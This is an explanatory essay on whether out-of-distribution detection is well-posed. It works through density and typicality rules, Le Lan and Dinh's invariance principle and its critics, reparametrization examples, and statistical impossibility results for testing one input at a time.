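# Whether out-of-distribution detection is well-posed without prior assumptions about what counts as an anomaly

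## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and when a problem is well-posed

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a machine-learning model's training data. For example, a classifier trained only to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs must label a picture of an airplane as one or the other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and notes that the classifier can assign high confidence to the wrong label. An OOD detector checks the picture before anyone acts on that label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) adds the example of a driving system that should warn the driver and hand over control when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training. The paper dates the name "OOD detection"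 to 2017, though statisticians had already been detecting outliers for decades.

The airplane is an easy case. A cartoon of a dog is harder, and so is a photograph of a breed missing from the training set. Researchers disagree about whether the task has a definite answer for such inputs before someone specifies which departures from the training data count as anomalies.

### The vocabulary of the task

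Normal data, including the training data, come from the in-distribution, P. An anomaly, or OOD input, comes from a different distribution, the out-distribution Q, which the detector's designer usually does not know in advance. Li and colleagues instead use "anomaly" only for a point that differs strongly from the other data, which may be a rare draw from P.

The support of a distribution is the region where it places any probability, however little. The distribution's density at a point is probability per unit of volume. Density can exceed 1, so it is not itself a probability. For example, a distribution spread evenly over an interval of length 0.1 has density 10 throughout that interval. Adding up the density over a region gives the probability of that region.

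Yang and colleagues divide the differences between Q and P into two kinds. Semantic shift changes what the input shows, as when an airplane appears among cats and dogs. Covariate shift changes how the input looks while its class stays the same, as with the cartoon dog. Most work on detection aims at semantic shift. Researchers more often use covariate shift to test whether a classifier still works, since a good dog classifier should perhaps recognise the cartoon rather than reject it. Whether a picture counts as an anomaly can therefore depend on the purpose.

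A detector computes a single number, the score, from an input and flags the input when the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames this as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the input x comes from P, and the alternative is that x comes from some Q in a family of candidate out-distributions. At a given threshold, the false positive rate is the share of normal inputs the detector wrongly flags, and the power is the share of anomalies it correctly flags. The false positive rate depends only on P, but the power depends on Q, so a detector has no single power until someone specifies Q.

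Not all papers count false positives this way. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positive class, so their false positives are anomalies that the detector misses. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), which compares detectors on images of marine plankton, reports false positive rates that differ significantly between the two conventions.

To avoid fixing a threshold, researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random normal input scores as more normal than a random anomaly. A value of 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score as more normal than the normal data. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing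 images, using the network's uncertainty about the digit class as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, but the network still classified some garments with high certainty and some digits with low certainty. Like power, the AUROC depends on the particular pair of P and Q.

### Hadamard's conditions and the problem of rarity

A detector receives one input at a time. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) remarked in *WAIC, but Why?* that the task "may seem ill-posed at first glance" because it amounts to comparing two distributions with a single draw from one of them. They still pursued it because systems that answer requests from anonymous users face this situation.

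In mathematics, a problem is ill-posed if it fails any of three conditions that Jacques Hadamard proposed in 1902: a solution exists, it is unique, and it is stable, meaning that it changes continuously with the problem's data. A standard example is calculating an earlier temperature distribution from the final one, where a small error in the final measurements can produce a huge error in the answer. Mathematicians commonly repair an ill-posed problem by adding an assumption, such as that the solution is smooth.

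To apply the conditions to OOD detection, let the data of the problem be P and a tolerated false positive rate, say 5%. A solution divides all possible inputs into a normal set that holds 95% of P's probability and a remainder to flag. Such divisions exist. Stability matters in practice because people estimate P from finite samples, and an error in the estimate can move the boundary. But the dispute remains even if we know P exactly, so the condition at issue is uniqueness.

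The natural thought is that anomalies are rare, so that one should flag whatever P seldom produces. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, observe that rarity does not single out a division, because infinitely many sets hold 95% of the same distribution. Their illustration is the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One can keep the middle, from −1.96 to 1.96. One can keep everything below 1.645 and cut off only the upper tail. Or one can cut out a thin strip around zero and keep every number more than 0.063 away from it. Each choice flags exactly 5% of normal inputs, and they disagree about nearly everything else:

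| Set kept as normal | Input 0 | Input 1.8 | Input −3 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (−1.96 to 1.96) | pass | pass | flag | flag |
| Upper tail removed (below 1.645) | pass | flag | pass | flag |
| Central strip removed (more than 0.063 from zero) | flag | pass | pass | pass |

Whether the last row is a sensible choice depends on what might go wrong. If the numbers are standardised readings from a sensor and a fault adds 3 to every reading, the middle set catches 85% of the faulty readings and the set without an upper tail catches 91%. Removing the central strip catches about 0.06%, far worse than flagging 5% of readings at random. If the faulty sensor instead sticks near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02, removing the strip catches 99.8% of the faulty readings and the other two rules catch practically none. P and the false positive rate are the same in both cases, and only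 Q differs.

### Low density as the definition

The classic way to pick one of the many sets is to estimate the density of the training data and flag any input whose density falls below a threshold. This rule comes from Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Bishop wanted to know when a trained network's outputs would stay reliable in routine industrial use, and he tried his procedure on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. For the standard normal distribution and a false positive rate of 5%, the threshold is a density of about 0.058, compared with 0.399 at the peak, and the rule keeps the middle set.

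Choosing the shortest set restores uniqueness, apart from ties where the density is flat. Of all the sets that hold 95% of the bell curve, the central interval is the shortest, with a length of 3.92. But this choice assumes something about where anomalies fall. It also assumes a way of measuring length, so expressing the same data in different coordinates can change the answer.

Bishop's rule has a further oddity in many dimensions, where the missing strip at the centre no longer looks perverse. Choi and colleagues consider a standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image. The density is highest at the origin, yet nearly all draws land in a shell about 28 away from it. At a 5% false positive rate, Bishop's rule accepts every point within about 29.2 of the origin. A rival rule accepts only the typical set, the inputs whose log-density is close to its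 average under P, which here is a shell between radii of about 26.6 and 29.4. Both sets hold 95% of the probability, but the rules disagree about the origin, which is the most normal input possible under Bishop's rule and a clear anomaly under the rival rule.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that a model can assign higher likelihood (the model's density) to unfamiliar images than to the images it was trained on. They trained Glow, a neural network that computes this density exactly, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of things such as dogs, horses and trucks. They then measured the likelihood of images from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood, the training photographs averaged 3.386, unseen CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464,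 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the average gap between house numbers and unseen CIFAR-10 photographs is about 3,300 bits per image, a factor of about 2 to the power 3,300 in density.

The whole histogram of house-number scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few unusual images did not cause the difference. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, as did models trained on Fashion-MNIST and tested on MNIST. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers. Choi and colleagues also reported the result for models trained on CIFAR-10 at about the same time.

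The models in these experiments are now eight years old, so the finding is no guide to what current systems can do, but it still matters for defining the problem. Bishop's rule, applied to those models, would have classified the house numbers as normal, and hardly anyone would accept that result. Either the models had estimated the density badly or low density was the wrong criterion. The choice between these explanations depends partly on whether anomalies can lie where normal data also fall.

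### A different source as the definition

An older definition, from Hawkins's *Identification of Outliers* (1980), concerns how a point was generated. It describes an outlier as an observation so deviant "as to arouse suspicions that it was generated by a different mechanism". Deviation is evidence of a different mechanism, but either can occur without the other. If a working sensor's readings follow a standard normal distribution, about one in twenty falls outside ±1.96, while a broken sensor stuck at zero produces readings exactly at the mean. The definition also does not specify in what respect an observation must deviate.

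Li and colleagues define the task by the mechanism that produced a point, without requiring the point to deviate. The task is to answer "is this point drawn from a different distribution?" Valdenegro-Toro instead defines the task by deviation, as rejecting "any input that is dissimilar with the training set". If the training set contains cats and dogs, he counts foxes and houses as OOD, along with any cat or dog breeds the set lacks. *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (2026) uses a much narrower criterion, under which an input is OOD when its label is none of the training classes. A dog of a missing breed is then in-distribution because its label is still "dog".

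The same photograph is OOD under one of these definitions and not under another. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that some authors count only new classes, while others also count changes of style, context or domain. Engineers who have to certify a system tend to settle the matter by stipulating a definition. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), OOD means outside the operational design domain, a stated description of the conditions under which the system has to work safely. The term then has a definite boundary because someone specified those conditions beforehand.

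### Three questions that are easy to run together

The complaint that OOD detection is ill-posed can mean several things, and a good answer to one version may leave the others untouched.

Calling the problem ill-posed can mean that the distribution P, even when known exactly, does not determine which inputs are anomalies. The bell curve example suggests that this is true, and Le Lan and Dinh argue that anomaly detection can be ill-posed without prior knowledge.

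Suppose, though, that an anomaly is defined as an input from any Q other than P. Hadamard's first condition, existence, then requires a test with useful power against every such Q. Each of the three rules for the sensor fails badly against one fault or the other, but that does not show that every rule must fail. Someone who knows that these are the only two possible faults can divide the 5% allowance between them, flagging readings above 1.96 and readings within 0.031 of zero. That rule catches about 85% of the shifted readings and 88% of the stuck ones. A theorem is needed to settle whether a similar rule can work when the list of faults has no end.

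Someone building a detector for photographs must also learn it from a sample of P, usually without any anomalies. A good test may exist for a given family of out-distributions even if normal examples alone are not enough to find it. With enough normal sensor readings, a learner can estimate the cut-off at 1.96 by counting, but it cannot learn from those readings that a broken sensor sticks at zero.

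## How changing the representation changes what looks anomalous

People can usually record the same observation in several ways. For example, they can describe a colour by its amounts of red, green and blue, or by its hue, saturation and brightness. A reparametrization is a change of description that can always be reversed. Low density singled out one set of anomalies for the bell curve only after we had chosen a scale for measuring length. Le Lan and Dinh examine what happens when the scale changes. They assume a perfect model of the density of normal data, so none of their results depends on a badly trained network.

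### The invariance principle

The argument starts from classification. The label "dog" describes an object, and a photograph is one record of that object, affected by the lens, the lighting and the file format. Researchers have trained classifiers on JPEG data, on features from other networks and on encrypted images without changing the labels. If someone transforms every image with an invertible map f, a perfect classifier for the original images can be turned into one for the new images by first undoing f. With limited data, one format may be easier to learn from than another, but that advantage should disappear with unlimited data and a flexible enough model.

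Le Lan and Dinh treat "normal" and "anomalous" as labels that should not depend on how the input is represented. Their invariance principle states that, given unlimited data and model capacity, the result of an anomaly detection method should not change under any continuous invertible reparametrization. The false positive rate can stay the same under such a change, because if the flagged inputs have a total probability of 5% under the normal data distribution P beforehand, the same inputs have a total probability of 5% afterwards. Their probability density, however, does change.

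### One distribution in three sets of coordinates

Suppose darts land evenly across a round board of radius 1, and let x be a dart's distance from the centre. Few darts land very close to the centre because there is little board there, so x has density 2x between 0 and 1. Someone then records z = x^k instead, for some positive k. Each z comes from only one distance, so the two records contain the same information.

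The change-of-variables formula gives the density of z. For an invertible map f of a single number, it reads:

new density at f(x) = old density at x ÷ |f′(x)|

The derivative f′(x) measures how much the map stretches the line near x. The density falls where the map spreads points apart and rises where it squeezes them together. In several dimensions, the Jacobian determinant replaces the derivative and measures the local change in volume. For the darts, the formula divides 2x by kx^(k−1).

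| Recorded number | Density, in terms of x | At x = 0.1 | At x = 0.99 | Least dense 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (k = 1) | 2x | 0.2 | 1.98 | x below 0.224 |
| x² (k = 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none, the density is flat |
| x⁴ (k = 4) | 1/(2x²) | 50 | 0.51 | x above 0.975 |

Suppose darts land uniformly on a board of radius 1. If we record each dart's distance from the centre, Bishop's low-density rule flags darts near the centre. If we record the fourth power of the distance, it flags darts near the rim, and no dart is flagged in both cases. If we record the square, the density is the same everywhere, so the rule can't single out any darts. A classifier that separates darts by whether they landed more than halfway out can give the same answers in all three cases, with cut-offs at 0.5 for the distance, 0.25 for the square and 0.0625 for the fourth power.

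Changing the units doesn't change how the points rank by density, because multiplying every distance by 1,000 divides every density by 1,000. The ranking can change only if the new representation stretches some regions more than others.

The typicality rule does somewhat better on the dartboard. For every power k except 2, the 5% of darts whose log-density is furthest from the average are those with x below 0.224. At k = 2, every dart has exactly the average log-density, so the rule cannot separate them.

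Uneven stretching also affects the bell curve in 784 dimensions, where Bishop's rule accepts the origin and the typicality rule flags it. Spherical coordinates describe each point by its distance from the origin and 783 angles. Changing to these coordinates multiplies the density by the distance to the power 783 and by a factor that depends on the angles. The density then falls to zero at the origin and, along any direction, peaks at a distance of about 28, so Bishop's rule flags the origin too.

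### Giving the data any density one likes

Squaring x flattened the dart distribution because x² is the cumulative distribution function of x, the probability that a dart lands closer to the centre than x. Replacing each value by its cumulative probability flattens any continuous distribution of a single number. For several numbers, Le Lan and Dinh use the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement, which replaces the first coordinate by its cumulative probability, the second by its cumulative probability given the first, and so on. This stretches the space around each point by the product of the coordinates' conditional densities, which equals the original density there. The new density is the original density divided by this stretching factor, so it is 1 everywhere and the data fill a cube evenly.

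Da Costa, Mucsányi and Hennig (2025), in *Geometric Gaussian Approximations of Probability Distributions*, prove that a smooth, invertible map can turn a Gaussian into any distribution whose density is smooth and nowhere zero. Inverting one such map and then applying another turns any distribution of this kind into any other.

Neither low density nor typicality distinguishes one point in the cube from another, even though the cube contains the same data as before. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that if anomalies are ambiguous there, anomaly detection in general should be just as difficult.

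Flattening is one case of a broader result, their Proposition 1. It applies when the density is strictly positive over a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Pick any continuous score s that stays above some positive number. A continuous invertible map then exists that makes s the density of the data in the new coordinates. For a single number between 0 and 1 with density p, the map is:

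f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t)/s(t) dt

The derivative of this map is p(x)/s(x), so dividing p(x) by it gives s(x). With several coordinates, the map changes only the last one, integrating the same ratio along it while holding the others fixed. As a check, in the dartboard example a constant score of 1 gives the integral of 2t, which is x². The score 1/(2x²), which is highest at the centre, gives the integral of 4t³, which is x⁴.

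Someone could use this freedom to make a detector fail deliberately. If a region of undoubtedly normal inputs holds less than half of P's probability, they could set s to 0.1 inside it and 1 outside. In the new coordinates, Bishop's rule can then flag the normal region and pass everything else, including every true anomaly. The typicality rule makes the same mistake, because the average log-density is closer to the value outside the region, where most of the probability lies.

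There is also a map that gives the anomalies low density, but building it requires knowing which inputs should get a low score. Le Lan and Dinh add that the same problem occurs in compact representations whose axes correspond to meaningful properties, since stretching one axis is enough to reorder the densities.

### Swapping two points while the distribution stays the same

One might try to remove this freedom by fixing the shape of the distribution in advance. Glow, for instance, maps images to a latent space, internal coordinates in which the training images should follow a standard normal distribution. Because we know that distribution's shape, we might hope to know where its anomalies lie.

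Proposition 2 rules this out for data with two or more dimensions. For any two points inside the region, some continuous invertible map swaps the points and their densities while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

The map first flattens the distribution into a uniform one on a cube. It then stretches the cube at right angles to the line between the two points, until there is room for a ball that is centred midway between them and contains both. Next, it rotates each point in the ball through an angle of π(R − r)/(R − r₀), where r is the point's distance from the centre, R is the ball's radius and r₀ is the distance of the two points from the centre. The angle is half a turn at r₀, so the two points change places, and it falls to zero at R, so the rotation joins continuously with the surroundings, which do not move. Each shell of the ball turns without stretching, so the data inside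 remain evenly spread. Finally, the map undoes the stretch and the flattening, which restores the original distribution.

This needs at least two dimensions, because on a line, a continuous invertible map that preserves the distribution can only leave every point where it is or swap each pth percentile with the (100 − p)th.

Take a two-dimensional bell curve with one input at the centre and another 4 standard deviations away, where the density is about 3,000 times lower. Suppose a change of representation swaps the two inputs but leaves the overall distribution the same. The inputs then exchange density scores. A typicality test, which compares an input's log-density with the average, is also affected. The average hasn't changed, so if the test counted only one of the inputs as typical before the swap, it counts only the other as typical afterwards.

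A Gaussian latent space fails for the same reason. Many invertible maps carry the training images to the same normal distribution but place different images near the centre. Da Costa and colleagues mention the mildest case, where rotating the Gaussian gives another valid map. A rotation keeps every point at the same distance from the centre, so it leaves the scores unchanged, unlike the maps in Proposition 2.

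The proposition shows that such maps exist, but not that a trained network would find one. In practice, the network's architecture and training make some maps more likely than others, so its scores depend on them as well as on P.

### Pixels, particle collisions and image features

These constructions are deliberately hostile, and nobody designs a camera to confuse an anomaly detector. Le Lan and Dinh therefore give an example in ordinary pixel values. They generate a 125-by-125 image whose pixels come from three groups:

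| Group | Range of each colour value | Volume | Share of pixels | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 to 10 | 1,000 | 99.89% | about 0.001 |
| White | 255 to 256 | 1 | 0.10% | about 0.001 |
| Dark grey | 10 to 11 | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |

Anyone looking at the image would pick out the few white pixels against the black. But the white pixels are rarer than the black ones and more concentrated by the same factor, so the two have equal density. Bishop's rule and typicality therefore both classify the white pixels as normal and flag only the dark grey ones.

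The paper gives the white group's weight as 1001⁻³, which looks like a misprint for 1/1001. Only 1/1001 makes the two densities agree, and with the printed weight an image of this size would almost certainly contain no white pixels.

The grey pixels are also the rarest group by simple counting, so flagging them is not absurd. The failure is passing the white pixels, which seem anomalous because white is far from black, a distance that density ignores.

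In particle physics, the choice of coordinates comes up in routine work. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider hope to find collisions that known physics does not explain, without specifying in advance what those collisions look like. Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, tested how three methods respond when the coordinates change:

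- An autoencoder compresses each input and then reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error marks an anomaly. The physicists trained it on background events only, meaning events from known physics.
- A normalizing flow, the family to which Glow belongs, estimates the density of background events directly. A low density marks an anomaly.
- A weakly supervised classifier learns to tell a pure background sample from a mixed sample that also contains some signal, without being told which events in the mixture are signal. Its output estimates how much more common an event is in the mixture than in the background.

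The first test used artificial data with two coordinates. The background followed a standard normal distribution in each coordinate, and the signal followed the same distribution shifted up by 1. Signal made up 10% of the events in the mixed sample. The physicists ran all three methods on the original numbers, on their cumulative probabilities, and on tanh(x + 2), which squeezes large values together and so raises the background density where most of the signal lies.

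The autoencoder and the flow performed reasonably well in the original coordinates. Both failed to find the signal after the cumulative transformation and systematically discarded signal events after the tanh transformation. The weakly supervised classifier performed equally well in all three sets of coordinates.

The second test used simulated collisions from a public challenge, the LHC Olympics. Each event produces two main jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. In the signal events, a hypothetical heavy particle decays into two lighter ones with masses of 500 and 100 GeV (gigaelectronvolts, a unit physicists use for mass), so the jet masses help identify these events. Physicists often replace a mass m with its logarithm because the masses cover a wide range. By the change-of-variables formula, this multiplies the density by the product of the two masses, which raises the density of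 events with heavy jets relative to those with light jets.

Kasieczka and colleagues trained flows on background events in both versions and compared the 1% of events that each ranked as most anomalous. The two selections shared only about 20% of their events, though two unrelated selections would have shared about 1%. A seemingly harmless preprocessing step would therefore have changed most of the collisions studied by someone following up the top events.

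When the physicists added the signal, the performance of the autoencoder and the flow again depended on the coordinates, though less than with the artificial data. The autoencoder's performance changed more than the flow's. The classifier's performance again did not change, but it had an advantage over the other two methods because its mixed sample contained examples of the signal. The paper concludes that no set of coordinates is best in advance, although some set will be best for a given signal and method. It suggests that physicists try several.

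For photographs, the usual alternative to pixels is features learned by a neural network. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call density-based detection "inherently space-dependent". They used a diffusion model to estimate the density of the features that ResNet-18, an image classifier, computes just before it chooses a class. One test used CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the pair on which Glow gave the anomalies higher likelihoods than the normal data. Using low density in feature space to identify anomalies gave an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.945 for the best of the six established methods in the comparison.

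The results were much worse for ImageNet-200, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. The diffusion model's AUROC was 0.52 for anomalies that resemble the training data and 0.64 for more distant ones, compared with 0.84 and 0.94 for the best established methods. A simple Gaussian model of the same features scored 0.71 and 0.77, so the diffusion model had probably estimated the density badly.

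The contrast with Glow also does not isolate the effect of changing coordinates. ResNet-18 discards information, so the pixels cannot be recovered from its features, and class labels shaped those features during training. The experiment does show that density can fail as an anomaly score in one space and work in another on the same two collections of images.

### The case against the principle

Reviewers for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rejected an earlier version of Le Lan and Dinh's paper, mainly because they did not accept the invariance principle. appliedAI TransferLab recounts this in its review of the paper, agrees with the reviewers, and offers a story about an unlucky measurement. Some scientists know that the states of a new kind of particle are spread evenly between 0 and 1, except in one short interval where the density is half as high. They want to find the interval but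 cannot measure a state directly. They can only compare two particles to see which has the higher state, so for each particle they record the share of other particles with a lower state.

That share is the cumulative probability, so the recorded numbers are evenly spread no matter where the interval lies, and no amount of them will locate it. A method that obeys the invariance principle and learns only from the data it receives must return the same particles whether it receives the shares or the true states. It therefore cannot find the interval from the true states either, although a simple histogram of them would reveal it.

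According to TransferLab's derivation, a method trained only on normal data must, to satisfy the principle, fix a region of the flattened cube before training and flag any point that lands there. For a single number, this means flagging fixed percentiles. One such rule for the dartboard flags the lowest and highest 2.5% of distances, which means x below 0.158 or above 0.987, whatever the power k. Another flags the middle 5%, from 0.689 to 0.725. Both rules satisfy the principle, so invariance alone does not determine which darts are anomalies.

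In two or more dimensions, Proposition 2 guarantees that for any two points inside the region, some map exchanges them while preserving P. A rule that uses only P receives the same input before and after the map, so it must flag the same set. But the principle requires the flagged set to move with the map, so the rule must flag both points or neither. Since this is true of every pair, the rule must flag every point inside the region or none of them.

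If we rewrite a set of labelled images in new coordinates, each image keeps its label, and a classifier can use the labels to learn the right rule again. Anomaly detection differs because unlabelled normal data offer no such help. Le Lan and Dinh suppose that an object is anomalous or normal however we record it. That may well be true, but it does not follow that a method can work out which it is from P, the distribution of normal data, alone.

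A method can give the same results in every representation if it also uses a guess about how anomalies are distributed. Reparametrizing the data multiplies the density of normal data and the assumed density of anomalies by the same factor at each point, so their ratio doesn't change. Le Lan and Dinh consider this approach promising. TransferLab would rather drop invariance as a general requirement and make practitioners responsible for choosing suitable coordinates. Both approaches require extra information, either about how anomalies are distributed or about which coordinates are suitable.

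### Whether natural coordinates are enough

Tan (2020), in *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations*, also finds the principle too strong and questions what a method would gain from working in every representation rather than working well in some. On this view, whether the principle is realistic depends on what an anomaly is. It seems natural to define anomalies as points of low density in the original form of the data. A perfect density model would then find every anomaly by definition, and the hostile maps would be irrelevant.

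This position is consistent, and it makes the task well-posed by stipulation, but deciding which form is the original is difficult. Le Lan and Dinh point out that manufacturers tuned photographic film and image sensors to perform well on the "Shirley Card", a reference photograph for colour balance, and that many image collections have been arbitrarily downsampled, so pixel values already reflect such decisions. The physicists had two reasonable ways of writing a jet's mass, and the dart thrower can reasonably record either a distance or an area.

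The choice of coordinates can still reflect knowledge of the problem. An engineer may record sound in decibels because equal steps in decibels matter equally for the machine. Järve and colleagues prove that low density is the best possible score when anomalies are spread evenly over the chosen space. If stray darts are equally likely at every distance x from the centre, we should record x and flag the centre. If they are equally likely at every value of x⁴, most of them land near the rim, and we should flag the rim. Defending one set of coordinates as natural therefore means making a claim about the anomalies, which may be right or wrong.

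Tan proposes a weaker requirement, that scores should stay the same only under the symmetries we know the problem has. For example, rotating or shifting a whole system of particles should not alter its density. Such knowledge is often available and removes some arbitrary differences between inputs, but it usually leaves others. The dartboard looks the same from every angle, so a sensible score should ignore a dart's direction. The distance, its square and its fourth power all meet that requirement, but they flag different darts.

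### Discrete data and impossible inputs

The change-of-variables argument applies only to continuous data. With discrete data such as text, each possible input has a probability rather than a density, and renaming the inputs does not change it. But the choice of what counts as a single input is still arbitrary. Suppose a collection is 4% cats and 96% dogs, with the dogs split evenly among 48 breeds. Each dog breed is rarer than cats if we count breeds separately, since each makes up only 2% of the collection, but cats are the rare ones if we count by species.

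For text, Le Lan and Dinh mention the choices of how to divide it into tokens (the units a language model processes), whether to merge different forms of a word, and even which language to use. They are more comfortable with probabilities over such categories than with densities, because someone has to choose the categories deliberately, which makes the assumption explicit.

Their continuous constructions work only in regions where P has positive density throughout, because no smooth invertible stretching can turn zero density into positive density. A dart at x = 1.2 has missed the board, and it is anomalous whether we record its distance, the square of that distance or its fourth power. If every anomaly lay outside the support of P, a perfect model of P could flag them all in any coordinates.

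## Why no single-input test catches every kind of anomaly

An engineer who knows that a sensor can fail only by shifting upwards or sticking near zero can write one rule that catches most readings from either fault. In the broadest form of OOD detection, an anomaly may come from any distribution other than P. Suppose we know P exactly, so that estimation error can't explain a failure, and the test has to decide on one input at a time.

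*A Power Analysis of the Conditional Randomization Test and Knockoffs* (2020) contains a small example of the difficulty. P is spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 1, and there are only two possible out-distributions, one spread evenly over the lower half of that range and one over the upper half. Both differ greatly from P, but choosing a half by coin toss and drawing a number from it produces numbers distributed exactly as P. A test's average power against the two must therefore equal its false positive rate. If a test flags 5% of normal inputs and catches 8% of the anomalies from the lower half, it catches only 2% of those from the upper half.

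We sample from a mixture of distributions by picking one of them at random and drawing from it. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. A classical theorem of Lucien Le Cam applies when all the distributions have densities with respect to a common reference measure. In that case, the largest gap between power and false positive rate that a test can guarantee against every candidate out-distribution equals the smallest total variation distance between P and any mixture of the candidates. *A complete characterization of testable hypotheses* (Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf, 2026) extends the theorem to all other cases, where the guaranteed gap can be smaller than this distance.

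For the two sensor faults, a rule with a 5% false positive rate caught at least 85% of the readings from each, so every mixture of the faults is at least 0.80 away from P. If the candidates are all distributions except P, the distance from P to the nearest mixture is zero, because P is a mixture of its own lower and upper halves. No test can then guarantee more power than its false positive rate.

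### Same scores, different inputs

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove a related result about any given score, even one computed from exact knowledge of P. For each such score, there is an out-distribution Q, different from P, on which the test's power equals its false positive rate at every threshold (Proposition 1). The AUROC is then 0.5, the same as for random guessing. The only condition is that some set of score values has positive probability under P and that several different inputs remain possible once we know the score is a particular value in that set.

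The proof treats a draw from P as having two stages. The first stage draws a score, and the second draws an input from among those with that score. Q keeps the first stage and changes the second. For each score in the set, Zhang and colleagues divide the inputs into a group A and the rest, both with positive probability. They then make group A rarer by multiplying its probability a by some λ between 0 and 1 and rescaling so that the total is still 1:

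new probability of A = λa ÷ (λa + 1 − a)

If A has probability 1/2 under P and λ is 1/2, then A has probability 1/3 under Q. Q therefore differs from P, but its scores have the same distribution. Any test that flags inputs based only on their scores will flag inputs from Q as often as inputs from P.

Ordinary scores for photographs meet the condition because they reduce thousands of pixel values to one number. A score can fail to meet it by encoding the whole input, as when we use a sensor's reading as its own score. Such a score still doesn't give us a universal test, because the mixture argument applies at any fixed threshold. For example, a test that flags every reading above 1.645 never catches the sensor that sticks near zero.

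Zhang and colleagues illustrate the proposition with a standard normal distribution in two dimensions, scored by log-density, which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. They draw points from this distribution and move each one, without changing its distance, onto the ray that runs diagonally up and to the right. The line would be obvious in a plot, but the log-densities have the same distribution as before. Typicality also fails to detect the change because it uses only the log-density. To create a second out-distribution, they flip the sign of a point's second coordinate whenever its two coordinates have different signs. This moves all the points into two opposite quadrants but again leaves their log-densities unchanged.

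A test on direction can catch the ray by flagging every point within 9 degrees of the diagonal, a sector that contains 5% of normal points. The table compares this test with Bishop's low-density rule and with a rule that splits the allowance equally between them. The table also includes two more out-distributions, the opposite ray and a distant ring of radius 10.

| Rule (about 5% false positives) | Diagonal ray | Opposite ray | Two quadrants | Distant ring |
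|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag distances above 2.45 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Flag directions within 9° of the diagonal | 100% | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Flag distances above 2.72 or directions within 4.5° | 100% | 2.5% | 7.4% | 100% |

The combined rule does well against the diagonal ray and the ring because its designer had those two in mind. Against the opposite ray, it does worse than flagging inputs at random.

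*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* extends the proposition by constructing two different out-distributions with the same score distribution as P, so the score cannot separate either of them from P or from each other. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-10, established detectors separated normal photographs from several kinds of anomaly with high AUROCs. But the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily, and using the score to identify the kind was much less accurate.

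The paper proposes recording several statistics for each input, which can narrow the blind spot, just as adding direction to distance did for the ray. However, the proof still applies whenever those statistics leave some detail of the input undetermined. Even if they determine the input completely, the test must still decide whether to flag it or pass it, and the argument from mixtures applies to that decision.

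A single photograph also contains thousands of numbers, which a test can treat as a sample. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) train a network that maps normal photographs to vectors of independent standard normal values. For each new photograph, they test whether the values in its vector follow the standard normal distribution and whether they are correlated across positions. They need only normal photographs to set the false positive rate. They test for one particular form of dependence because, as they acknowledge, no single test can detect every form. If a camera froze on an ordinary frame that passed both tests, every repeat of that frame would also pass, and the tests would miss the fault.

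### Why statisticians ask for an alternative

In 1933 Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed how to construct the most powerful test at a given false positive rate, but their method requires a specific alternative. The test flags the upper tail if the alternative is that the sensor has shifted upwards, and a strip around zero if the alternative is that it has stuck there. Statisticians who can't specify an alternative often use a goodness-of-fit test, which compares a whole sample with P. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, measures the largest gap between the sample's cumulative distribution and P's.

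Janssen (2000), in *Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests*, worked out how widely such a test can spread its power. He treats each way of departing from P as a direction in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and the size of the departure as a distance. For a test with false positive rate α, take the largest difference between power and α in each direction, up to a distance K. Over any set of mutually perpendicular directions, these differences satisfy:

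sum of (largest difference)² ≤ α(1 − α)(exp(K²) − 1)

With α at 5% and K at 2, the right-hand side is about 2.55. At a distance of 2, the best one-sided test for a single known direction has a power of 64%. A general test with 55% power in some direction exceeds its false positive rate by 0.5 there, which uses up 0.5² = 0.25 of the 2.55. It can therefore reach 55% in at most 10 perpendicular directions. It can reach 15% in at most 254, so its power is below 15% in the infinitely many that remain.

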